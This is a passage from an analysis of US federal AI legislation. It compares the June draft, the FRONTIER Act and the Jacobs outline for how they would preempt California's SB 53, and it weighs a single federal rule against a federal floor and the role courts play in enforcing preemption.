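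Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiry date.

### The Senate draft and the November outline

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would override state AI laws. It would also make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September, so the bill's exceptions were unknown.

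The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. States would get more in return for giving up their own rules than they would have under the 2025 moratorium.

On 19 November, three other House members published their own plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The plan is said to preserve stronger state laws, which would make it a floor. An outline can leave open how to decide which law is stronger. Deciding this could be difficult if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but covered fewer developers.

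None of these plans was close to becoming law when its sponsors released it. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears that a weak federal law would delay stronger ones.

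### What California could still do

Suppose California wanted to keep SB 53 and then go further. The table compares the two published texts with a simple floor.

| California rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's framework and incident reports | Displaced for three years | Displaced, on the sponsors' reading | Kept where at least as strict as federal law |
| A tougher independent audit of safety frameworks | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Allowed |
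| A ban on releasing models that fail the developer's own safety tests | Displaced for three years | Possibly allowed | Allowed |
| Published summaries of training data | Displaced for three years | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Safety rules for children's chatbots | Uncertain if they require retraining | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row shows an odd result of the FRONTIER Act. The Act would stop California from requiring a developer to disclose its test results for catastrophic risks, but its list of covered areas does not clearly include an outright ban on the model. A developer could still argue that such a ban interferes with the federal system for emergency orders. Judges sometimes displace a state law for that kind of conflict even if Congress has not expressly done so.

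SB 53's protection for employees might also survive the FRONTIER Act, since none of the three areas covers retaliation by employers. That would be useful, because the July bill dropped the June draft's federal protection.

California would lose fairly little if federal law displaced SB 53 as it stands. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from the state law. The FRONTIER Act would add annual audits and would cover some developers that spend heavily but earn too little to count as large under SB 53. California's main loss would be the power to change its rules later. Residents of the 47 states without such laws would gain most.

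An international standard would have much less effect on these American laws than on the AI Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement. Neither law requires the developer to meet a particular international standard or treats meeting one as enough to comply. The same ISO/IEC text could therefore limit what a regulator in France may require, while a developer in California would only have to describe how it incorporates the text.

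### Arguments for one rule and for a floor

Supporters of a single federal rule point out that developers do not train a separate model for each state. An article in Lawfare argues that one state's experiment can therefore change the AI that people use in all the others. The White House made a similar case in March 2026, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. There is also a democratic argument for a single rule, since Texans cannot vote out the Californian legislators whose rules shape the models they use.

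This argument is strongest for rules about training and weakest for rules about disclosure. Publishing a safety framework does not change the model that a Texan uses, unless the developer improves the model to avoid embarrassment. The states have also largely avoided a patchwork so far. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in the three laws as substantially identical. A state law is also not invalid just because it has wide effects in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

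Bullock's own case for federal rules is that a federal agency could oversee auditors better than a state can. Illinois requires independent audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. Auditors may therefore compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. This is a good reason to have a federal law, but a law that set only a floor could also provide for licensing. The better reason to include preemption is political. Obernolte wanted it in exchange for the safety duties, and a bill without it might lose the Republican votes it needs.

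The case for a floor depends on future state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed and that the ones that became law were more modest and close to what the industry already does. On that record, a ceiling would block very little. Bullock replies that the risks will grow and that states will pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. States have also acted faster than Congress. McDaniel wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026) that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but warned that the process might not be quick.

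An expiry date is a reasonable compromise, since it makes Congress either return to the subject or give the states their powers back. Three years is a long time in AI, but much shorter than the indefinite ceiling in the July bill. That bill's narrower list of subjects is also an improvement. The best version would combine the expiry date with the narrower list, so that states lost only the powers the federal government was using, and only temporarily.

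### Courts and binding duties

Preemption is powerful in both the EU and the US because courts enforce it. A developer can itself challenge a Californian law, and a federal judge can block the law within weeks. Judges in EU countries must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law, and the European Commission can seek fines against a government that keeps them. By contrast, an exporter that objects to a food rule has to persuade its government to complain to the WTO, and the EU kept its hormone ban for decades despite losing there. An international ceiling with the same wording as Section 121 or Recital 1 would therefore probably restrain a determined government much less.

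Courts also protect stricter rules. If Congress set a minimum standard with a savings clause that clearly preserved stricter state laws, California could rely on that clause against a developer in court. Country D could be less confident in a similar clause in an AI treaty, because a trade panel might decide that it did not have to consider the treaty.

When the EU or the United States displaces a local rule, it can also set its own rule in its place. Under the FRONTIER Act, California would lose control over incident reports, but developers would still have to send reports to a federal official. By contrast, if a trade panel ruled against Country D's testing requirement, D might have to withdraw it while Country A still required no tests.

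Section 411 of the June draft would have American agencies form coalitions with like-minded governments to promote standards led by the private sector. China could join only if the US trade representative certified that it complied with WTO rules. Such a coalition, like a closed network of safety institutes, probably could not write a standard that counts under the TBT Agreement, but it could promote an ISO/IEC standard that does.
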